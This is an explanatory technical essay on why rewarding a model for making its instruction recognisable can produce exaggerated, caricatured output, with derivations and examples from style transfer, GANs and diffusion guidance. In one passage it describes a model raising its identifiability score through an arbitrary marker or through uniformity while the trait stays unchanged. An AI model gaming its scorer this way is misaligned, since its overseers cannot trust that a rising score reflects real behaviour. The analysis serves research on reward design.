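# Training for identifiable behaviour and the exaggeration of traits in AI models

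## What does it mean to train for identifiable behaviour, and what is a caricature?

Training for identifiable behaviour loosely refers to machine-learning methods that reward a model when an observer, usually a second model, can tell from the output alone which instruction or label the model received. The instruction may be a principle to follow, a persona to play or a writing style. For an image generator, it may be just the class of thing to draw. These methods appeal to engineers partly because they can work without people writing or ranking example answers. However, a model trained to make its instruction easy to recognise may exaggerate it.

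Suppose a user asks a language model to make the sentence "Gotta see both sides of the story" slightly formal. The sentence comes from a collection of about 110,000 informal sentences with formal rewrites, introduced in Rao and Tetreault's *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (2018). During training, a classifier scores the model's answer by estimating the probability that it is formal rather than casual. The human rewrite in the collection, "You have to consider both sides of the story", might score 0.90. "It is incumbent upon one to accord due weight to both accounts" might score 0.99. The second rewrite would win, although nobody would call it slightly formal, because the score doesn't take the word "slightly" into account.

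Those scores are invented, but rewards of this kind exist. In *Thank you BART! Rewarding Pre-Trained Models Improves Formality Style Transfer*, Lai, Toral and Nissim (2021) fine-tuned two existing models, GPT-2 and BART, on Rao and Tetreault's sentence pairs. (Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower job.) One of their rewards was the classifier's probability for the target style minus its probability for the source style. Both models are tiny by present standards and the work is dated, but its simple setup makes the mechanism easy to see.

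It also shows that the reward doesn't discourage stiffness, but encourages it only while the score can still rise. One informal source sentence, all in lower case, praised the singer Omarion. GPT-2's rewrite began "I say Omarion. He has the hair clothes and body", which is hardly stiff, but the classifier gave it 1.000. Capital letters and somewhat tidier punctuation were enough for the top score, so a stiffer rewrite could not have scored higher.

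The hypothesis is that rewarding a model for making its instruction recognisable from its behaviour favours exaggerating a trait over expressing it to the appropriate degree. This could hold for only some training methods, and a model may also exaggerate for reasons unrelated to this reward.

### Telling apart and matching

The *conditioning* is the input that should shape the behaviour. It can be a principle, persona, style instruction, user profile or class label. A *distinguishability objective* scores output by how well an observer can identify the conditioning from the output. The observer always chooses from a set of alternatives, called the *contrast set*. In the formality case, the alternatives are formal and casual.

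The make-up of the contrast set matters a good deal. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, rewarded rewrites of Yelp reviews with a classifier that sorts text into five grades, from very negative to very positive. A model that receives a request for "positive" and produces something gushing now lands in the wrong grade and loses reward. With only formal and casual to choose from, no wrong grade lies beyond formal. (The five-grade version has the same gap at its ends, since nothing lies beyond "very positive".)

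A *matching objective* scores output by how closely it follows the distribution of real examples for the same conditioning. Ordinary fine-tuning on human-written answers is the standard case. If people who write formally use "incumbent" once in ten thousand sentences, a model that matches them will use it about that often, and will score worse if it uses it much more. Under a distinguishability objective, the same word is useful evidence of formality, however rare it is among people. Many real systems mix the two objectives. Lai and colleagues kept the ordinary training loss on human rewrites and added two rewards, one for style and one for overlap with the human wording.

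Distinguishability objectives come in three main families:

- Contrastive methods compare how probable an output is under its own conditioning with how probable it is under the others in the contrast set, or compare several outputs under one conditioning. Training widens the gap.
- Classifier-guided methods use a separate classifier that already knows the categories. Its score can serve as a reward in training, as in the formality case, or it can push an image generator towards a class while the image takes shape. A number called the *guidance strength* sets how hard the push is.
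- Discriminator-based methods train the observer together with the model. In robotics, for instance, a discriminator network may learn to guess from a robot's movements which skill code the robot received, and the robot earns reward when the guess is right.

The term "discriminator" is used for models that serve opposite purposes. *Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer* (2020) calls its style loss discriminator-based, but the scorer is a style classifier, and the loss pushes the classifier's score as high as possible. In the classic adversarial image generator, the discriminator has to separate real pictures from generated ones, and the generator does best when the two are indistinguishable, so it is trained to match real pictures.

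Many of these methods are based on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the conditioning, and vice versa. Suppose a model receives one of four principles at random. If a reader can always name the principle from the answer, the answer carries two bits of information about it, which is enough to identify one option out of four. If the reader can only guess, it carries none. Two bits is the maximum here, so once the reader is certain of the principle, making it more obvious doesn't increase the mutual information, just as stiffer prose would not have raised a formality score of 1.000.

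In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) applied a contrastive version of this to written principles for language models. They warned that a model that over-optimises the objective can produce "gibberish". The usual remedy is to keep the new model close to a *reference model*, normally the one from which training began, often by subtracting a penalty that grows as the new model's output probabilities drift from the reference model's. Fränken and colleagues instead kept the early rounds of training short, and reported that the penalty had not helped in their first tests.

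Such a penalty can restrain exaggeration because it limits every kind of drift from the reference model. But it is not based on how strong a trait should be. If the reference model is already too stiff, the penalty keeps the new model about as stiff.

### Two tests for a caricature

The most useful precise definition of exaggeration comes from the study of drawings. *A Definition of Caricature and Caricature and Recognition* (Perkins, 1975) defines a caricature as "a symbol that exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms". A norm is a point on a scale, such as the average nose length, and it is individuating if some people fall above it and others below. A drawing exaggerates if the person's true measurement lies between the norm and the measurement in the drawing. For example, if the average nose is five centimetres long and a senator's is six, a cartoon that gives the senator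 a nine-centimetre nose exaggerates.

Exaggeration and identification can each occur without the other. A cartoonist who lengthens every nose exaggerates but singles nobody out. A portraitist who leaves out fine detail to bring out the broad structure of a face may make the sitter easier to recognise without exaggerating anything. Perkins counted neither as caricature. Perkins also left humour and ugliness out of the definition, and it doesn't require a picture, so a writer who overdoes another writer's mannerisms is caricaturing that writer.

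The norm depends on what the subject is compared with. Perkins pointed out that Gulliver is a giant in one population and a pygmy in another, so the same man would call for opposite caricatures. Similarly, exaggerating a rather flat profile makes it flatter if the norm is the average face, but deepens its curves if the norm is a straight line. In training, the contrast set supplies the norm. A polite business email stands out from text messages by its full sentences, but from legal contracts by its friendliness. With contracts as the contrast set, pressure to be recognisable could make a model chummy.

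According to Perkins, viewers read a caricature in two ways at once. They know it is false as a record of measurements, but it can still be true as a report of tendencies, because the subject's nose really is longer than most. Fantelli (2024), in *Caricature, recognition, misrepresentation*, goes further and argues that caricature does not in itself misrepresent, since exaggeration along a face's visible tendencies preserves the likeness. Whether or not caricature counts as misrepresentation, the two readings explain what could go wrong in training. An observer who only has to name the conditioning will succeed if the tendency is right, even when the measurement is well off.

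Exaggeration often seems to help people recognise faces. Rhodes (1998), in *Coding spatial variations in faces and simple shapes*, summed up studies in which people recognised caricatures as well as, or better than, accurate pictures. *Superportraits*, Rhodes's book on the subject, extends the effect to other animals and to computer recognition systems. However, Rhodes's older *Identification and ratings of caricatures* describes two studies that found no advantage over photographs, though it suggests that this may be because photographs hold far more information than a line drawing. Where caricatures are recognised only as well as accurate pictures, a reward for recognition would give a model no reason to exaggerate.

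In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) applied Perkins's definition to language models that answer in the voice of a persona. They first check whether an observer can distinguish the answer from the one the model gives with no persona, and then whether it exaggerates what sets the persona apart. From here on, *caricature* means output that an observer can distinguish from the default and that exaggerates the features that set it apart.

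Cheng, Piccardi and Yang argue that being identifiable is not enough to make a simulation a caricature. On some topics, opinions differ greatly between demographic groups, and a faithful simulation should show those differences. If a simulated dairy farmer and a simulated commuter sounded alike on milk prices, the simulation would have failed by leaving out a real difference.

A high score from a style classifier does not by itself show that a model exaggerates the style. Lai and colleagues' classifier was right about 87.0% of the human-written reference sentences in one half of their data. It recognised the target style in 92.3% of the GPT-2 system's output and in 85.9% of the BART system's. The GPT-2 system may have scored higher than the human writers because it exaggerated the style, but it could equally have written fewer borderline sentences or picked up habits that this classifier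 happens to respond to.

### The right degree, by three standards

*Degree* is how strongly a trait, style or value shows in an output, on a stated scale. For formality, Rao and Tetreault had people rate sentences from −3 (very informal) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (very formal), with +1 labelled "somewhat formal". *Overshoot* is expression stronger than the reference degree, and expression that matches it is *calibrated*. Overshoot is broader than caricature, since a model that writes too formally whatever the request overshoots without caricaturing anything.

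A classifier's probability measures how likely a sentence is to be formal, not how formal it is, so a sentence can be certainly formal but only mildly so. Researchers have often treated the probability as a measure of degree anyway. *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization* (2024), for example, uses the classifier's output directly as its measure of "target style strength". Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer*, had already tested this practice on formality in four languages. Two-way classifiers did well on extreme sentences but worse towards the neutral middle, where most system output lay and where anything "slightly formal" belongs. In the earlier papers they reviewed, classifier scores and human judges disagreed about the most successful system 59% of the time. They recommended models that predict where a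 sentence falls on the formality scale.

A scale still needs a reference point, and there are three plausible places to find one.

Matching objectives use the human or data distribution as their standard, meaning that the model should express a trait as strongly as people do under the same conditioning. This standard is available wherever there are enough real examples, and it reflects whatever those people were doing.

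Another standard is the level the user requested. For readability, Gu and colleagues built a reward that peaks when the text's measured level matches the requested one and falls equally for overshooting and undershooting. Even models without special training have difficulty hitting a requested level. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) call a model calibrated when its output follows directly from the control setting. They found that the language and image models they tested by prompting were seldom controllable on simple tasks. Showing that training caused a model to miss the requested level therefore requires comparing it with the same model before training.

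The remaining standard is what the situation calls for. Patreucha (2026), in *Formal Adequacy Index (based on Polish-language material)*, estimates how formal a text is from its language and how formal it is expected to be from its context, such as the relationship between writer and reader. The index is the observed formality minus the expected formality, so it is positive when the text is more formal than expected and negative when it is less formal. Some deviation is allowed in each direction, and the two tolerances can differ. In court, for example, slight pomposity may be more acceptable than a little slang. Patreucha presents the index as a framework with a preliminary implementation, and the tolerances have not yet been tested.

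The same sentence can meet one of the standards and fail another. Suppose the user asks for "somewhat formal", and the model returns a rewrite that readers place at exactly +1. The formal rewrites that people wrote for Rao and Tetreault's training set averaged only 0.12. For this example, I assume what the court and the sister below expect.

| Standard | Reference degree | Verdict on a rewrite at +1 |
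|---|---|---|
| Human formal rewrites | 0.12 | Overshoots by 0.88 |
| The request, "somewhat formal" | +1 | Calibrated |
| The situation: a letter to a court | +2 | Falls short by 1 |
| The situation: a text to a sister | −1 | Overshoots by 2 |

The gap of 0.88 is less meaningful than it looks because it compares two different kinds of measure. The 0.12 is an average from an automatic rater whose scores correlated with human judgments at only 0.56, while the +1 for the request comes from a verbal label. Patreucha cautions that putting two measures on the same numerical range does not make them mean the same thing.

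## Why would a reward for being identifiable favour exaggeration?

In the formality example, the stiff rewrite scored 0.99 and the human one 0.90. A gap that small may not change a model's behaviour much, because training usually also penalises drift from the reference model. We can calculate where the reward and the penalty balance, at least for a perfectly optimised model.

### The best response to the reward

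Write c for the conditioning and y for an output. The observer gives the probability q(c|y) that y came from c. The reference model produces y with probability p₀(y), and the new model with probability p(y). Training looks for the p that makes this quantity as large as possible:

expected log q(c|y) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

"Expected" means averaged over the new model's outputs. The logarithm is 0 when the observer is certain of the right conditioning, and becomes more negative as the probability the observer gives it falls. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures drift. It is the average of log [p(y)/p₀(y)] over the new model's outputs, and is 0 only if the two models behave identically. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalised, so a large β keeps the model close to its reference.

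Both terms are averages over the same outputs, so they combine into one:

−β × expected log [ p(y) / (p₀(y) × q(c|y)^(1/β)) ]

The bottom of the fraction is the reference distribution multiplied by the observer's probability to the power 1/β. Its values don't generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution, t:

t(y) = p₀(y) × q(c|y)^(1/β) / Z

In terms of t, the objective equals β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ t). Training cannot change Z, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals t, so a perfectly trained model matches t, the reference distribution tilted towards whatever the observer recognises.

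Textbook proofs of this formula use calculus, as does the step-by-step proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the proof needs only the fact that KL is never negative. The formula holds for any reward with an upper limit, including log q(c|y), which can never exceed 0. Physicists and control theorists knew the formula long before researchers applied it to language models, where it also underlies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training on pairs of answers.

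Suppose the reference model leaves the informal sentence unchanged 60% of the time, gives the human-style rewrite 35% of the time and the stiff one 5% of the time. The formula then gives these shares:

| Output | Observer's probability of "formal" | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged sentence | 0.10 | 60% | 14% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Human-style rewrite | 0.90 | 35% | 74% | 73% | 0.05% |
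| Stiff rewrite | 0.99 | 5% | 12% | 27% | 99.95% |

At β = 1, the reward mostly does what its designer hoped. The model returns the sentence unchanged only 14% of the time instead of 60%, and most of its answers are the human-style rewrite. At β = 0.01, the power is 100, so the small gap between 0.90 and 0.99 almost entirely determines which answer the model gives. How much a model will exaggerate therefore depends on the strength of the penalty as well as the score gap.

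### Counting the evidence twice

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) lets us read the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior belief about what to write and the reward is the evidence. When the reward is log q(c|y), the observer's verdict counts 1/β times. It counts once at β = 1, and at β = 0.1 it counts as if ten independent observers had reached the same verdict.

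Counting the observer's probability once can be exactly right. Suppose the reference model hasn't seen the conditioning and reproduces the overall mix of formal and casual human writing, and the observer's probabilities are accurate for that mix. By Bayes's rule, p₀(y) × q(c|y), after rescaling, is then the distribution of human formal writing. The distinguishability objective therefore has the same optimum as a matching objective, and the model doesn't overshoot.

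The match no longer holds if β is below 1 or, even at β = 1, if the reference model is already conditioned on the instruction. A language model usually has an instruction such as "write formally" in its prompt, so the reference model already writes more formally than it would by default. The reward then counts the same evidence a second time. This could be a useful correction if the reference model responded too weakly to the instruction, but if it already responded to the right degree, the reward makes the trained model too formal.

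The anchor can also move. Some methods replace the reference model during training with the latest version of the model being trained, and *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that the tilt can then accumulate. If the observer stays the same, ten perfectly optimised rounds at β = 1, each using the previous round's model as its reference, multiply the original distribution by q(c|y) ten times. The result is the β = 0.1 column of the table, although no single round looks weakly anchored.

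The formula shows the direction of the pressure better than it predicts exact percentages, because real training departs from it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms optimise only approximations of this objective, and a run may stop long before it reaches the optimum.

### A reward that never runs out

Three examples using a single trait scale show how strongly exaggeration depends on the form of the reward. Suppose a reader can score each output on a scale from casual (low) to formal (high). The scores for each kind of output form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds lie within 1 point of the centre.

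In the first example, default outputs centre on 0 and human outputs with the trait centre on 1. The reward compares how probable an output is with the trait and without it. For these two curves, the likelihood ratio is

p(y|trait) / p(y|default) = exp(y − ½)

The logarithm of this ratio is y − ½, which rises by the same amount with each step along the scale. Multiplying the default curve by the ratio to the power g gives a curve proportional to exp(−y²/2 + gy). This is again a bell curve with standard deviation 1, now centred at g.

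At g = 1, the model expresses the trait exactly as strongly as people do. At g = 3, it centres on 3, which is three times as strong as it should be. Because a ratio like this has no upper limit, neither does the overshoot. Equal increases in g move the model by the same amount, however obvious the trait has become.

Image generators come close to this case. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe the most common form of guidance as implicitly aiming at a distribution of this kind, with the guidance strength in place of g, though the sampling procedure doesn't reach it exactly.

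### A reward that runs out

In the second example, there are two equally common kinds of output, formal (centred on +1) and casual (centred on −1). The observer is a classifier that chooses between them. Its probability of "formal" is 1/(1 + exp(−2y)), which is 0.5 at the midpoint, 0.88 at the human level of +1 and 0.998 at +3. The model starts from the human formal curve, as a well-behaved model would with the instruction in its prompt, and training multiplies this curve by the classifier's probability raised to the power w.

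| Power w | Most common degree | Classifier's probability there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reward) | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1.68 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 2.46 | 0.99 |

The peak still moves, but a tenfold stronger reward now moves it by less than 1. The classifier's confidence is already fairly high at the human level, and as it rises, further exaggeration adds less and less reward. This *saturation* slows the overshoot but never quite stops it, because the probability can always get a little closer to 1.

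How the designer turns the classifier's output into a reward matters just as much. The same output can be expressed as odds, meaning the probability of "formal" divided by the probability of "casual". For these curves the odds are exp(2y), and rewarding their logarithm would put the peak at 1 + 2w, which is 3 for w = 1 and 21 for w = 10. The odds contain the same information as the probability, but they keep growing after the probability has levelled off.

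The probability levels off because its denominator includes formal writing. Up to a constant, it is the height of the formal curve divided by that of the whole mix of formal and casual writing. Formal writing makes up half of that mix, so a sentence can never be more than twice as probable in formal writing as in the mix. The odds divide by the casual curve alone, and casual writers can be a million times less likely than formal ones to produce a given sentence. A contrastive reward can therefore grow without limit unless it compares the trait with a mix that includes the trait.

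Saturation could weaken exaggeration considerably in practice, because real outputs differ in many respects. A paragraph may reveal its formality through dozens of small choices, so that a classifier is nearly certain of even an ordinary example. In an idealised model of image generation, Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, found that overshoot fades as the number of dimensions grows, because the classes separate and the extra push from guidance vanishes. That argument requires classes that separate cleanly, whereas "somewhat formal" and "quite formal" may overlap however long the text is.

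### Neighbours on both sides

The third example has three equally common levels of formality, centred on 0, 1 and 2, and the user asks for the middle one. The probability the observer gives to the middle level is highest at y = 1, where it is 0.45, compared with 0.88 in the previous example. Overshooting now loses reward, because the probability falls to 0.35 at y = 2 and 0.18 at y = 3, where outputs look more like the top level.

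If the model starts from the human curve for the middle level, the reward leaves its centre at 1, however large w is, but makes the outputs more alike. At w = 10, their standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.4. A graded reward can also correct a model that starts too strong. If the reference model centres on 3 when asked for the middle level, w = 1 lowers the peak to about 2.4, whereas the KL penalty alone would have kept it at 3.

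In both classifier examples, the reward pushes the output at any point on the scale by an amount proportional to the requested level minus the observer's average guess. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a guidance formula with the same structure. When the middle level is requested, the push stops once the output reaches 1, because the average guess there is exactly 1. When the top level is requested, the average guess can approach 2 but never reach it, because the observer has no higher level to guess. The push therefore weakens but always points outwards.

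The outer levels therefore behave much like the two-class example. The peak for the top level moves from 2 to 2.37 at w = 1 and to 3.41 at w = 10, and the peak for the bottom level moves down by the same amounts. At w = 10, the finer contrast set produces a shift of 1.41, about twice the 0.68 in the two-class example. The neighbouring level is 1 away instead of 2, so the observer stays unsure over a greater distance, and moving further out still earns more reward. Near neighbours restrain exaggeration only if at least one of them lies on the stronger side.

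A designer could easily fix this by adding a fourth level at 3 that no user requests, only so that the observer can recognise text that is too formal. The observer's probability for level 2 would then peak at a formality of about 2.16, and no reward strength could push a model that starts at 2 past that point.

All this assumes that training settles at the optimum. Wu and colleagues studied guidance towards the middle of three clusters in a line. With small enough steps, the middle cluster became tighter. But with strong guidance and coarse steps, it split in two and the halves moved towards the outer clusters, because each correction overshot the centre by more than the last. An overly aggressive training run could conceivably make a harmless graded reward harmful in the same way.

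### The ceiling on contrastive rewards

Many contrastive methods use a quantity called InfoNCE, a lower bound on mutual information that is easy to compute. Take K candidate conditionings, one of them the true one. A scoring function gives each a positive number for how well it fits the output, and the reward is

log [ score of the true conditioning / average score of all K ]

The true conditioning is one of the K candidates, so the average is at least the true conditioning's score divided by K. The fraction is therefore at most K, and the reward at most log K. With four candidates, the ceiling is two bits, and each doubling of the number of candidates adds one bit. The two-class example has the same kind of limit for the same reason, which is that the bottom of the fraction includes the top. The objective that Fränken and colleagues used for written principles combines two scores of this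 kind.

With four candidates, if the observer gives the true one a probability of 0.97, the reward is already 1.96 bits out of a possible two. Further exaggeration can add at most 0.04 bits. Near the maximum, there is therefore little incentive to exaggerate unless the penalty for drift is tiny.

More candidates raise the ceiling, but the choice of candidates matters more. Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021) studied networks that learn to match two views of the same image in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*. In their illustration, a network can tell a stick from random other images by the stick's overall shape. If the other images share that shape, the network also has to pick up the embossed detail. They also point out that the bound underestimates the true information whenever that exceeds log K, where K is the number of candidates.

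The same reasoning should apply to a model that writes. If the alternatives to "be somewhat formal" are "write as a recipe" and "answer in rhyme", any formal-sounding answer will be matched to the right instruction, even an absurdly formal one. If the alternatives are "be slightly formal" and "be very formal", the answer has to show how formal it was asked to be. A thousand unrelated alternatives would allow a much higher maximum reward than these two similar ones, but would give much less control over the degree of formality.

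### Cheaper ways to be recognised

Even when the reward has plenty of room to grow, exaggeration is only one way to increase it. We can compare the different ways by the size of their KL penalties. Moving a bell curve with standard deviation 1 by a distance d produces a KL divergence of d²/2, and the penalty is β times that.

A model can also become easier to identify by making its outputs more uniform instead of exaggerating them. In the two-class example, 16% of human formal outputs fall on the casual side of the midpoint. Moving the centre from 1 to 2 reduces this share to 2.3%, with a penalty of 0.5. Halving the standard deviation while keeping the centre at 1 gives the same reduction, with a penalty of only 0.32.

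The model could also stop producing borderline outputs. If it dropped every output on the casual side of the midpoint and changed nothing else, its average degree would rise from 1 to 1.29. Its strongest outputs would be no stronger than before, but a researcher who compared only averages would report overshoot.

Hou, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier*, found this pressure in an older family of image generators. These generators were rewarded both for producing images that a discriminator took for real and for producing images that a classifier assigned to the requested class. In their analysis, the classifier adds a term that reduces uncertainty about an image's class, which pushes images away from the boundary between classes. Where real classes overlap, a faithful generator has to produce some ambiguous images, but the classifier reward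 penalises these, so the images within each class become less varied.

A model can also become recognisable without changing the trait. Suppose it receives one of two instructions, "be formal" or "be casual", equally often, and half of its reference answers to each begin with the word "The". If it began every formal answer with "The" and no casual one, and changed nothing else, an observer that noticed the pattern could always tell which instruction the model had received. The mutual information between instruction and answer would reach its maximum of one bit, but the formal answers would be no more formal than before.

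This marker also requires little drift from the reference model. Its KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69, because each surviving answer becomes twice as probable. To reach 99.9% accuracy through tone alone, a model that starts from 0 for both instructions would have to move its formal answers to about +3 and its casual ones to about −3, with a KL divergence of 4.5 each. No method can convey the same information with less drift than the marker, because the average KL divergence from a shared reference model is at least the mutual information produced, and one bit is 0.69 in these units.

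Researchers who train robots know that a reward for recognisable skills can leave the differences between those skills small. *CIC* (2022) gives the example of an agent on a ten-by-ten grid that has to make four skills recognisable. If each skill takes it to a different neighbouring square, the mutual information is already at its maximum, although the agent visits only four of the hundred squares. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that mutual information doesn't depend on scale, so small differences count as much as large ones if the observer can detect them reliably. To get larger movements, they had to make the reward grow with the distance travelled.

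Whether a marker works depends on the observer. A classifier that learned formality from human sentences will not give a higher score for an arbitrary "The", unless it has accidentally learned such a quirk. An observer that trains alongside the model can learn any code the model develops. A contrastive method that uses the model's own probabilities as the observer can do the same, because the model that produces the marker also assigns it a high probability. In such systems, a rising identifiability score does not by itself show how strongly the model expresses the trait.

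### What the theory predicts

The derivation doesn't support a blanket claim that rewarding identifiable behaviour produces caricature. It predicts overshoot under some conditions and little or none under others:

- **Unbounded ratios.** If the reward is a likelihood ratio or log odds with no upper limit, overshoot should keep growing as the reward gets stronger. If the reward is a probability or has an InfoNCE ceiling, overshoot should grow much more slowly once the observer is nearly certain.
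- **Coarse contrasts.** Overshoot should be greater when the contrast set contains nothing stronger than the requested level, as with "formal" against "casual". Adding more alternatives shouldn't help if they are all weaker or unrelated.
- **Weak anchoring.** Overshoot should increase as the penalty for drift gets smaller, and also over repeated rounds that replace the reference model.
- **Graded contrasts.** Overshoot should shrink, and may disappear, when the observer has to tell the requested level from both a weaker and a stronger one. The most extreme level on offer should still overshoot.
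- **Markers and uniformity.** When the observer can learn arbitrary codes, identifiability may rise while degree stays put. Outputs for the same conditioning should become more alike even where their average degree is right.

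## What happened in image generators and robots?

Image generators gave these predictions an early large-scale test. In 2017, Odena, Olah and Shlens introduced the auxiliary-classifier generative adversarial network (AC-GAN), the older kind of generator mentioned earlier, which is trained to satisfy both a discriminator and a classifier. Diffusion models have since displaced GANs, but this work is still useful because it combines a reward for being recognisable with strong pressure to look real.

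### Pictures that avoid the boundary

Write x for a picture, c for its class and C(c|x) for the classifier's probability. AC-GAN's generator tries to minimise

mismatch with real pictures − λ × expected log C(c|x)

The discriminator supplies the mismatch. It looks at the whole collection of pictures and ignores their classes, so this part is a matching objective. The rest is a distinguishability objective, and λ sets its weight. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN*, showed that the classifier's part combines two separate pressures:

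−expected log C(c|x) = expected KL(Q(c|x) ‖ C(c|x)) + H(c|x)

Here Q(c|x) is the probability that the generator had been asked for class c when it produced x. The KL term is zero when Q matches the classifier's probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives a picture of a sled dog a 70% chance of being a husky and a 30% chance of being a malamute. Q matches if 70% of the generator's pictures like this one come from requests for a husky and 30% from requests for a malamute.

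H(c|x) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the class that remains once someone has seen the picture. It falls as pictures become easier to identify. The loss would have to subtract H(c|x) to leave only the matching part, but AC-GAN's loss lacks that term. Gong and colleagues proved that without it, even if the generator's pictures as a whole match the real ones perfectly, the generator does best by assigning every picture to its most likely class. It would draw the ambiguous sled dog for "husky" but never for "malamute".

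This causes a little overshoot. In the earlier example, formal writing centred on +1 and casual writing on −1. The same rule would make everything above the midpoint formal and everything below it casual, which moves the average formal output from 1 to about 1.17. A larger λ couldn't move it further as long as the outputs as a whole still matched real writing.

In experiments, AC-GAN mostly lost variety. Gong and colleagues built two groups of handwritten digits, one with equal numbers of ones and zeros and the other with equal numbers of twos and zeros, so a zero gave no clue to its group. Half of the generated digits should have been zeros, but AC-GAN drew fewer zeros as λ rose. When trained on photographs of faces, it drew very similar pictures for each person. These were near the centre of that person's real photographs, so they were too uniform but not caricatures.

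Gong and colleagues repaired the loss by adding a twin classifier trained only on generated pictures. The new loss rewards the generator when the original classifier recognises a picture's class and penalises it when the twin does. The twin's success measures how much information the generated pictures carry about their class, so penalising it restores the missing term, in effect subtracting a reward for that mutual information.

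The standard measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the features of generated and real pictures, and a lower score means a closer match. The repair cut the FID from 82.45 to 7.22 on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes, and from 184.41 to 23.75 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Another GAN, which matched pictures and classes jointly without a separate classifier reward, scored 8.92 and 22.77 on the same datasets, so the data did not cause AC-GAN's poor scores. AC-GAN did better with a very small λ, but its pictures within each class were still too alike.

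Hou and colleagues found that even with the twin classifier, the loss still contains a term that pushes the generated collection as a whole away from the real one. Their version uses a single classifier with separate labels for the real and the generated pictures of each class. In theory, this classifier rewards the generator only for matching the real collection.

### How guidance works

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. At each step, the model estimates the *score*, the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021. They took the score of a model trained without class labels and added the direction that raises a classifier's log probability for the requested class, after multiplying that direction by the guidance strength.

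Ho and Salimans then removed the separate classifier. Their classifier-free guidance trains one network both with and without the conditioning and combines its two estimates:

guided score = γ × (score with conditioning) + (1 − γ) × (score without conditioning)

By Bayes's rule, the difference between the two scores is exactly the direction in which an ideal classifier's log probability rises. At a guidance strength γ of 1, the unconditional part disappears and only the conditional model remains. Above 1, the formula extrapolates beyond the conditional model and away from the unconditional one, which represents pictures in general.

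People use guidance because diffusion models often produce poor pictures without it. But according to Pfrommer and colleagues, researchers have known from the beginning that FID is best when the guidance strength γ is small, while the Inception Score keeps rising as γ increases. The Inception Score depends on how confidently a classifier recognises the pictures and how many classes they cover. Past some point, pictures become easier to recognise but less like real ones. Very strong guidance also drives pixel values to their limits, which gives garish colours. FID worsens when pictures lose variety as well as when their features are exaggerated, so we can't separate the two using these scores alone.

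Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, followed samples through the denoising steps on simple one-dimensional data. Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance both bent the paths away from the boundary between the classes, more sharply at higher strengths. When they replaced a flexible classifier with a linear one and changed nothing else, the paths looked entirely different, and at a strength of 1 many samples ended in the wrong class. Guidance pushes samples towards what its classifier scores as typical of the class, even if the classifier is wrong.

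### Out to the edge of the class

Guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution derived earlier, in which the classifier's probability is raised to a power. Many researchers had assumed it did, but Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues proved otherwise in *What does guidance do?* (2024). The formula would hold if guidance tilted the distribution first and then added noise. Instead, guidance tilts the distribution at each noisy stage separately, and changing the order of the two operations changes the result.

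One of their cases is the earlier two-class example, with bell curves centred on +1 and −1. They proved that when guidance is strong, guided samples move outwards at a rate of roughly the square root of the guidance strength. The right-hand column below comes from solving their equation numerically for a sample that starts in the middle of the noise. The middle column shows where the tilt formula would put the most common sample.

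| Guidance strength | Tilt formula | Actual guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 1.68 | 3.7 |
| 101 | 2.46 | 10 |

Guidance mostly avoids the saturation that slows the tilt formula. It acts while the picture is still noisy, when the classes overlap and the classifier's output is uncertain even for a sample far out on the correct side. By the time the noise clears and that uncertainty disappears, guidance has already pushed the sample too far.

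In a more extreme case, all members of one class lie between 1.5 and 2.5 on some scale, and all members of the other lie between −2.5 and −1.5. A perfect classifier gives every member of the upper class a probability of 1, so raising that probability to any power favours no member over another. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that strong guidance towards the upper class still pushes nearly all samples towards 2.5, the end farthest from the other class. The exaggeration comes entirely from the intermediate steps of generation, because every finished sample in the class gets the same score.

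With exact scores, samples in this case end up inside the class, although strong guidance first carries them past its edge. But a trained model has little training data from beyond the edge, and a small error in its score there can keep a sample from returning. For any error above zero, Chidambaram and colleagues constructed a case in which sufficiently strong guidance almost always leaves the sample outside the class. This is a worst case, and it doesn't establish the guidance strength at which an ordinary image generator will fail.

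They looked for the same behaviour in real pictures. With handwritten zeros as one class and all other digits as the other, strong guidance made the pictures swing out and return, and the pictures looked best at a strength of 4. With ImageNet tigers, the swing did not appear even at a strength of 25, but the tigers moved further and further along the line from the average of the other classes to the average tiger. The largest strength at which all pixel values stayed within the valid range was 5.

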